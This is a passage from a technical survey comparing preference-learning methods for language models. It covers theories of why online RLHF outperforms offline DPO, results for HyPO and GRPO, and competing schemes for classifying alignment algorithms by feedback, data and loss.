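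Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if the reward model could give C an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers commonly clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. RLHF's advantage over DPO in this example therefore depends on the limit on the reward model's scores as well as on new samples.

The limit on the scores also has to be small compared with $\beta$. In the three-response example, let the scores lie between −1 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, scores of about 0.9 for A and −0.9 for B give A odds of roughly 9 to 1 over B, and a score of 1 for C gives it a probability of only 0.17%. With $\beta = 0.1$, scores of 0.09 and −0.09 give the same odds, but a score of 1 for C now raises its probability to 93%. The KL bound rises from 2 nats to 20, which is too loose to exclude even a policy that always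 writes C, since that policy is only 6.9 nats from the reference model.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) restate the result in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* but attribute it to online methods' ability to explore good responses missing from the data. Song and colleagues' proof relies on controlling the KL divergence, not on exploration. Raheja and Pochhi also define partial coverage as covering only the optimal policy, a weaker condition that Song and colleagues conjecture is not enough for RLHF.

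Moving probability to unseen responses can be correct. C might be better than both A and B, and share the features that made people prefer A. Song and colleagues construct a case with linear rewards in which DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data and correctly raises the probability of the best response, which isn't in the data. So a fall in the probability of the preferred responses in the data, as in Tang and colleagues' runs, doesn't by itself show that training has gone wrong.

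### HyPO: new responses without new feedback

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps DPO's stored pairs and adds the missing penalty. At each step:

1. The trainer loads a batch of stored pairs and computes the DPO loss.
2. The current policy writes new responses, which nobody judges.
3. The trainer uses these responses to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, and adds a penalty for it to the loss.

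HyPO is useful for separating the source of the responses from the timing of the feedback. Its feedback is entirely offline, but half of its update depends on on-policy responses. On TL;DR summarization with Pythia models, averaged over three seeds, the results were:

| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
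| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Unjudged samples raised the win rate by 4 to 6 points. In a general chat test, Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO raised the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

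HyPO's summarization results were still worse than those published for PPO. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not explain all of online RLHF's advantage, and suggest that a learned reward function might generalize better.

### When a reward model changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under ideal conditions, training a separate reward model has no advantage over training the policy directly on preferences. They assume that the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward. Both methods then fit the same preferences by maximum likelihood over the same set of functions, so they select the same function. RLHF must also turn that function into its optimal policy, but with perfect optimization this step loses nothing. The version of the result with a reference model also assumes that the policy can represent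 the solutions.

In practice the equivalence failed. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR, using DPO for both the offline and online runs. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same stored pairs. For the online run, the policy wrote 25 responses to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. The online version did about 10 to 12 points better than the offline one, with the same hyperparameters and number of updates. Training the offline DPO policy for another round on its own responses also improved it, without any new human preferences.

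Their procedure generates and ranks a whole dataset before training on it with DPO. By the definitions used here, the feedback is therefore offline, and the responses are on-policy only for the first update. The gain must come from the new responses, the reward model's rankings, or both, rather than from judging responses at every step.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations and found each of them incomplete:

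- **Better control of drift.** The online and offline runs used the same form of regularization, yet the gap remained. Earlier work had also found that adding a KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close it.
- **Easier optimization.** If extra samples helped simply by making the search easier, more of them should help more. Nearly tripling the number of training examples by adding prompts barely changed the win rate.
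- **More varied data for the reward model.** Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset from the starting model's own responses, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. A round of training on responses from the offline DPO policy still improved it.
- **Better generalization to unfamiliar responses.** Separate reward models did choose better responses from new samples, but they were also more accurate on held-out pairs like the training data. The advantage therefore needed an explanation that didn't depend on unfamiliar data.

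On the narrow dataset, where the stored pairs already came from the starting model, a round of online DPO from that model only roughly matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the online run mostly relabelled the same kind of response. But the result deserves more weight, because it suggests that some of the original 10-to-12-point gap came from the source of the stored responses.

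### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the idea that for many tasks, recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one. For such tasks, a reward model trained on limited data may find a simple rule that fits the preferences. RL then searches for a policy that is optimal under that rule, so the two stages together cover only policies that are optimal under some simple reward model. DPO has to search all policies, and many bad ones may fit the same data.

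But DPO also trains a reward model, implicitly, so why should its task be harder? The answer is that a policy chooses one token at a time. It has to know how promising an unfinished response is, while a reward model only has to score the finished one. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write the value of an unfinished response as

$$q(x,y_{\le t}) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{endings}\,\sim\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

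Suppose good responses have a reward of 1, bad ones have a reward of 0, and $\beta=1$. If the reference model produces a good response 10% of the time after one opening word and 50% of the time after another, the values of those words are 0.16 and 0.62. The policy has to learn both values, which depend on the reference model. The reward model only has to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

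Swamy and colleagues offer some support for the claim that judging summaries is simple. They found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as policy-sized ones. They then tested two tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, online training added only about 1 point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human reference summary, online training gave no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

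The results of these tests fit the explanation, but they also fit others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so stored data covers them better, and the coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, an accurate reward model would effectively have to encode each reference summary. If it couldn't learn them, its rankings would be poor, and almost no theory predicts that poor rankings would help.

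The explanation also predicts that the gap will disappear with unlimited preference data, because the data alone would eventually determine the right policy. But the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as Swamy and colleagues varied the dataset's size. They think summarization needs much more data than they had, which is possible but makes the prediction hard to test.

The generation-verification gap may not always exist for facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a robust gap on synthetic facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data, and cites an earlier study that found no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. If Swamy and colleagues are right, a separate reward model should help less with factual answers outside that range.

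### Can a model judge without learning to write?

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges the claim that implicit reward models perform poorly because they must also learn to generate responses. It proves that a policy can give every correct response an implicit reward at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while its chance of writing a correct response rises by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 148. If the reference model succeeds once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy could rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still succeed only about once in 7 billion attempts.

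They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward model, based on Pythia-1B, never generated a correct route, but it told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to implicit reward models' reliance on particular tokens. Training an implicit reward model to prefer one response may not raise the reward for a paraphrase, and may even lower it. Separate reward models depend more on the network's internal representation of the whole response. In experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models generalized better to test responses that were paraphrases or translations. But after training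 on general chat, implicit reward models did as well or better on mathematics and code.

This seriously weakens one part of Swamy and colleagues' case, where they infer from DPO's lower accuracy as a judge that generation is difficult. It does less to weaken the broader idea that RL against a simple judge helps find a good policy. A model that recognizes every correct route but can't write one shows why fitting preferences may not be enough.

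### When the models are too limited

The equivalence between RLHF and DPO assumes that the models can represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues study what happens when they can't, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. They measure performance as true reward minus the drift penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
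| **Policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

If only the policy is too limited, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO instead minimizes errors in predicting preferences, which can lead to a different policy. New data doesn't necessarily fix this. Shi and colleagues construct a case where online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling method designed for online DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, its errors carry over to the policy in RLHF, while DPO avoids them.

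When the reward model and the policy are too limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both. In this comparison, online DPO gets new labels from the true preferences, while RLHF with a fixed reward model doesn't. The advantage doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality because the new labels add information.

When a policy can't fit every preference pair, the source of the responses affects which pairs DPO fits poorly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) writes the DPO fit as a sum of prediction errors, each weighted by how often its pair appears. Changing the mixture of responses therefore changes which pairs have the larger errors, and collecting more of the same mixture won't fix them.

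Shi and colleagues also prove that with limited data RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even when both models are adequate. In their example, responses have two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error can fall to about $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is about $d/n$ because the value of an unfinished response depends on many more features. For $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and a million comparisons, the errors are about 0.00007 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

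That advantage requires a reward estimator that explicitly limits the number of features, which is generally impractical to compute. For a more practical estimator, Shi and colleagues prove only a bound of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or 0.008 here, which is worse than DPO's. The proof shows that a simple reward can be easier to learn, but not that ordinary reward-model training gets this benefit.

Their experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) agreed with the theory. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model, while DPO did better with a full policy and a weak reward model. A separate reward model also predicted preferences better than DPO when only a few thousand comparisons were available.

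### What new labels add

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study the case where the true source of preferences labels every new batch, so the puzzle doesn't arise. Training on a large enough batch brings the policy closer to the target, and the improved policy then writes responses that are more informative about the target. Coverage therefore improves during training, whereas existing analyses had usually treated it as fixed.

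On-policy DPO needs about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ measures how badly the starting model covers the target. In the worst case, any method that uses only the starting model's responses needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.1, that is $2.3C$ against $100C$, ignoring constants. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a simple linear form of policy, so the numbers don't apply directly to language models.

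Kim and colleagues also show that stored responses needn't be this inefficient if they come from a sampling distribution designed before training, which removes the dependence on $C$ and reaches the target in two rounds. Choosing informative responses in advance can thus provide much of the benefit of continuous on-policy sampling. On-policy training without such a design is limited because, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* points out, it mostly reshapes what the model already writes, so a good response that the policy never produces gets no feedback.

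### When the differences should disappear

The theories make different predictions about when each choice should stop mattering.

| Theory | Timing of feedback | Source of responses | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (Song and colleagues) | Doesn't matter if the judge is fixed | Stops mattering when stored responses cover everything the policy might write | Matters much less once DPO has an on-policy KL penalty |
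| Generation-verification gap (Swamy and colleagues) | Doesn't matter in itself | New samples are only a way to find the policy that the reward model recommends | Using a reward model stops helping when writing is as easy as judging, or with unlimited preferences |
| Limited models (Shi and colleagues) | New labels can help when both models are limited | Stops mattering for the final policy when the policy can fit all the preferences | RLHF and offline DPO tie when both models are adequate or share the same limits |
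| Improving coverage (Kim and colleagues) | New labels matter most when the starting model covers the target badly | On-policy sampling matters less when stored responses come from a well-designed sampler | Not compared, since both sides can use DPO |

Swamy and colleagues predict that the gap they describe would close with unlimited preference data. Shi and colleagues' results conflict with this because they allow a gap to remain permanently if a model is too limited. A larger policy should close that gap. An experiment that varied policy size and the number of preferences separately could help decide between the two explanations.

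A few existing results test these theories. *Humanline* (2025) cites earlier work in which PPO on static data performed about as well as offline DPO, which suggests that the source of the responses explains much of PPO's usual lead. In Tang and colleagues' experiment with IPO, shuffled replay lost most of the online benefit. None of these theories explains why the order mattered, because shuffling changes neither the dataset's coverage nor the simple rule behind its labels.

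## Other ways to classify the methods

A classification that replaced the old labels would have to place each method in exactly one class. That class should stay the same when a team switches from stored responses to fresh ones, since the algorithm hasn't changed. The classification would also have to help the team predict something useful, such as what a run will cost or how the trained model is likely to behave.

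### Counting the responses behind an update

Gao and colleagues describe a training run by its model, data, feedback and algorithm. The data is either on-policy or off-policy. The feedback is direct if it comes from stored human labels or a rule such as a unit test, and model-based if it comes from a reward model or another model acting as judge. Their scheme therefore keeps the distinction between online and offline, but applies it to the data and feedback rather than the algorithm.

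They then sort the algorithms into four classes:

- Point-wise methods work from one response at a time. Examples are PPO, rejection sampling fine-tuning and KTO, which learns from responses marked simply as good or bad.
- Pair-wise methods, such as DPO, IPO and SLiC, compare two responses.
- List-wise methods compare several. PRO, for example, trains each response in a ranked list against all the ones below it. GRPO is also in this class.
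- Training-free methods leave the language model's weights alone. Some improve the prompt, while others work on the output, for instance by discarding harmful text partway through a response and generating it again.

The training-free class doesn't fit the scheme that separates the other three, which is based on how many responses determine the gradient coefficient. Training-free methods have no gradient. They also fall outside Gao and colleagues' own definition of preference learning, which requires it to produce a new model. The name "training-free" is slightly inaccurate too, because one method in the class, Aligner, trains a second model to rewrite the first one's responses.

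For the other methods, the scheme still works when the data source changes. DPO is pair-wise whether its pairs come from a stored dataset or from the current policy. A team can also use the classes to decide what kind of labels to collect, since KTO can use a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down but DPO needs comparisons.

The choice of feedback is not completely independent of the choice of algorithm. Gao and colleagues point out that some small judge models can only compare two responses, not score each one. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses takes 120 judgements, whereas a reward model needs only 16 scores, so a comparison-only judge suits DPO much better than GRPO.

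A method's class is much less useful for predicting its computing requirements and behaviour. For example, PPO and rejection sampling are both point-wise, but they need very different numbers of models and treat bad responses differently.

### ReMax and GRPO

ReMax, like GRPO, is a policy-gradient method that does without PPO's value model. For each prompt, the policy writes one response $y$ by ordinary sampling and another, $\bar{y}$, greedily, which means picking the most likely token at every step. Every token of $y$ then gets the coefficient

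$$\delta = r(x,y) - r(x,\bar{y})$$

The coefficient is +1 if the sampled solution to a problem is correct and the greedy one is wrong, −1 if it's the other way round, and 0 if both are correct or both are wrong. The greedy response only provides the baseline, and the policy doesn't train on it.

ReMax can be classified as pair-wise because its coefficient takes two responses to compute, or as point-wise because its loss contains only $y$. GRPO has the same ambiguity, because each advantage depends on the whole group but each response enters the loss separately. In DPO, by contrast, both responses appear together in the loss.

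In an appendix, Gao and colleagues explain that they called ReMax point-wise and GRPO list-wise to keep the main text readable. This means they classified ReMax by its loss and GRPO by its coefficient. Their stated rules don't settle which to use, because they sort algorithms by the data needed for each update in one passage and by the number of samples needed to compute the coefficient in another.

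| Method | Class by coefficient | Class by loss | Class in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Point-wise | Point-wise | Point-wise |
| ReMax | Pair-wise | Point-wise | Point-wise |
| GRPO | List-wise | Point-wise | List-wise |
| DPO | Pair-wise | Pair-wise | Pair-wise |
| Rejection sampling, keeping the best of four | List-wise | Point-wise | Point-wise |

Classifying the methods by the coefficient alone would make the class depend on minor settings. GRPO becomes pair-wise with groups of two, as Wu and colleagues ran it, and PPO becomes list-wise if the trainer normalizes advantages across the batch. This normalization is an optional step in the sample code of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but it more than doubled PPO's score in Xu, Fu and colleagues' programming experiments.

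Rejection sampling has a similar problem. In the textbook's example of five prompts with four responses each, one response to the third prompt has a reward of 0.7 and another has 0.9. If the trainer keeps the best response to each prompt, the 0.7 response gets a coefficient of 0. If the trainer keeps the five best responses overall, the 0.7 response gets a coefficient of 1, and the trainer keeps no response to the fifth prompt, where the highest reward is 0.6. Under both rules, a response's coefficient depends on the other responses. It depends on the response alone only if the filter is a fixed test, such as whether the answer is correct.

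Classifying the methods by their loss is more stable. PPO, ReMax, GRPO and rejection sampling become point-wise, and DPO stays pair-wise. But this nearly restores the division between RL and DPO that Gao and colleagues wanted to abandon. The main difference is that it groups rejection sampling and KTO with the RL methods.

### Three axes

Raheja and Pochhi don't try to give each method a single class. They describe it by three choices, which they call orthogonal:

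- The preference model relates the quality of responses to people's judgements. Bradley-Terry is the usual one. Plackett-Luce extends it to rankings, KTO borrows from prospect theory (in which losses weigh more than equal gains), and game-theoretic methods allow for preferences that go in circles.
- Regularization limits how far the policy drifts. PPO has an explicit KL penalty, DPO has an implicit one, and some methods have no reference model at all.
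- The data distribution is online, offline or hybrid.

Online versus offline remains one of the three main choices, but an algorithm no longer has to be labeled as one or the other. Raheja and Pochhi, for example, describe iterative DPO as offline DPO turned into an online algorithm. Only the third choice differs between the two versions. In their summary table, however, they still label DPO "Offline" and PPO and GRPO "Online" without qualification.

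The regularization axis picks up differences that Gao and colleagues' classes miss. SimPO, for example, is pair-wise like DPO, but it has no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ is a target margin. Dropping the reference model saves memory, and dividing by length is meant to counter the tendency of preference-trained models to write longer and longer answers. Raheja and Pochhi also note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, while PPO applies its penalty throughout training. They think this is why DPO overfits more easily.

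The axes aren't fully independent, though, because choosing an explicit KL penalty partly determines what data a method needs. The KL divergence from the reference model is an average over the policy's own responses, so an explicit penalty normally requires sampling from the policy. This is why HyPO, which combines DPO with an explicit KL penalty, generates new responses even though all its preferences are stored.

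GRPO is an awkward fit too. Raheja and Pochhi list its preference model as Bradley-Terry, which makes sense if the rewards come from a model trained on comparisons. But when a rule checks the answer to a mathematics problem, there are no comparisons and so no preference model. They list GRPO's regularization as "Group relative", but subtracting the group's average reward only provides a baseline. GRPO's KL penalty is what limits drift from the reference model.

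They also present all these methods as cases of one general loss, but they list only DPO, IPO and SLiC. The loss is a convex function of the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair. It's hard to see how a loss defined on pairs would cover GRPO, which uses groups of responses, or KTO, which uses a separate label for each response.

Raheja and Pochhi claim that the scheme predicts behaviour. This is plausible for length, but they contradict themselves on mode collapse, where a policy ends up giving only a few kinds of answer. In their introduction they attribute it to KL penalties that are too strong, whereas in their table of failure modes they attribute it to weak regularization and recommend a stronger penalty. The second explanation fits the usual reason for having the penalty, but a developer deciding whether to raise or lower $\beta$ would get opposite advice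 from the two passages.

Their cost estimates need similar caution. They put the training cost of PPO at 4 to 8 times that of supervised fine-tuning, and DPO's at 1.5 times, without a clear source. The paper cited beside PPO is from 2022, two years before the Llama 3 model in that row. Even if the figures are right, they describe the usual way of running each method. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, PPO spent nearly all its training time generating responses. Online DPO also has to generate responses, so it could cost much more than 1.5 times as much as fine-tuning.

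### Surveys that keep the old division

Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, still divide methods into online and offline. DPO appears on both sides, as "Online DPO" and "Offline DPO", so their division really sorts training procedures, and it is reasonable when understood that way.

Some methods are still hard to classify. Winata and colleagues classify iterative DPO as online but call it a hybrid, because the policy generates new pairs for each round and then trains on them as a fixed dataset. They note that if each round contained only one pair, the method would essentially be online DPO, except perhaps for the choice of reference model.

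RRHF trains a model to rank responses, which can come from the model itself, other models or human experts. Winata and colleagues also count this method as online, although they say it collects the responses before training starts, which sounds offline. Gao and colleagues call it list-wise, although it breaks each list into pairs. Winata and colleagues do have a separate class for methods that work with either online or offline sampling, and DPO seems to belong there.

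Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the field by type of optimizer. It has separate chapters on policy-gradient RL, rejection sampling and "direct alignment algorithms", the group that includes DPO. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, an earlier web version of that last chapter, defines these as methods that pursue the RLHF objective without training a separate reward model or using an RL optimizer. Online DPO clearly fits this definition if a person or a general-purpose language model does the judging, but it meets only half of the definition if the judge is a reward model trained for the purpose.

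Lambert also says that a "core difference" between DPO and RL is that DPO's responses are not generated online, but describes online DPO later in the same chapter. The 2026 edition of the textbook draws the distinction more carefully. Its table of algorithms labels PPO and GRPO on-policy and DPO off-policy, and a note explains that these labels refer to how each method is derived and that most methods run slightly off-policy in practice.

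Classifying methods by their derivation is probably the best way to keep using the old terms for algorithms, because a method's derivation stays the same when a team changes its data.

### What the old labels tell an engineer

An engineer planning a training run needs to know whether the model will generate text during training, whether a judge has to be available, and how many models have to fit in memory. The engineer can tell from the label "online", in its common sense, that the model will generate responses during training and that a judge must be available to give live feedback on them. "Offline" means that an ordinary fine-tuning setup is enough.

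Training offline can also reduce memory use. A simple implementation of DPO runs the policy and the reference model side by side. If the responses are already stored, the trainer can instead run the reference model over the whole dataset once, save the results and unload it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this reduces peak memory use by 50%. Online DPO can't do this because the responses haven't been generated yet. Knowing only that an algorithm is DPO, or that it is pair-wise, is therefore not enough to estimate how much memory it needs.

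The label "RL" is less useful for planning. It once implied that a method used a value model, but GRPO and ReMax have none. RL methods don't always need a reward model either. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained using PPO with rewards for correct answers. Most later reasoning models rely on similar checks for correctness, and a reward model is optional.

### Six training runs under every scheme

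The table below compares the schemes on six runs. In the iterative DPO run, a reward model labels each round's new pairs. The rejection sampling run works like RAFT, with a fixed reward model scoring the responses.

Two of the runs have well-documented recent examples. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, trained on stored preference pairs in which Qwen 3 32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The label follows from which model wrote the response, which blurs even the distinction Gao and colleagues draw between data and feedback. DeepSeek-R1, also from 2025, is the best-known example of GRPO with checkable answers.

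| Training run | Old labels | Gao and colleagues | Raheja and Pochhi | Winata and colleagues | *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed reward model | RL, online | Point-wise | Bradley-Terry, explicit KL, online | Online (RLHF) | Policy-gradient RL |
| Offline DPO | Supervised, offline | Pair-wise | Bradley-Terry, implicit KL, offline | Offline | Direct alignment |
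| Iterative DPO | Supervised, online in rounds | Pair-wise | Bradley-Terry, implicit KL, hybrid | Online, but "hybrid" | Direct alignment |
| Online DPO | Supervised, online | Pair-wise | Bradley-Terry, implicit KL, online | Online | Direct alignment |
| Rejection sampling | Supervised, online in rounds | Point-wise | No obvious place | Online ("SFT-like") | A chapter of its own |
| GRPO with checkable answers | RL, online | List-wise | Listed as Bradley-Terry, group relative, online | Online (REINFORCE family) | RL with verifiable rewards |

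(The old labels use "online" in Gao and colleagues' sense, which counts a fixed reward model as live feedback.)

The schemes differ most clearly on the three DPO runs. Gao and colleagues and the textbook put all three in one class, while the other schemes separate at least the offline run from the other two. Rejection sampling is the hardest method to place. Raheja and Pochhi leave it out of their comparison, and it has no explicit or implicit KL penalty, so it has no position on their second axis.

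The practical requirements of the six runs follow a different pattern:

| Training run | When the policy generates text | When the judge works | Models needed during updates, besides the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed reward model | Every batch | Every batch | Reference, reward and value models |
| Offline DPO | Never | Before training | None, with saved log-probabilities |
| Iterative DPO | Between rounds | Between rounds | None, with saved log-probabilities |
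| Online DPO | Every batch | Every batch | Reference model and the judge |
| Rejection sampling | Between rounds | Between rounds | None |
| GRPO with checkable answers | Every batch | Every batch, but only a rule | Reference model, if there is a KL penalty |

Iterative DPO and rejection sampling have nearly identical requirements, but Gao and colleagues and the textbook both put them in different classes. Both schemes also group offline DPO with online DPO, which needs very different equipment. The old online/offline label predicts the first two columns well, especially with "in rounds" added as a middle option. No scheme reliably predicts the last column, which depends on the algorithm, the judge and whether the responses exist in advance.

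This problem comes partly from the three requirements themselves. Much of the cost of a run comes from generating and judging responses, so the cost changes when the data source changes. A label that stays the same through that change therefore can't predict the cost. A useful description needs at least two labels, one for the algorithm and one for the run, as in "online DPO".
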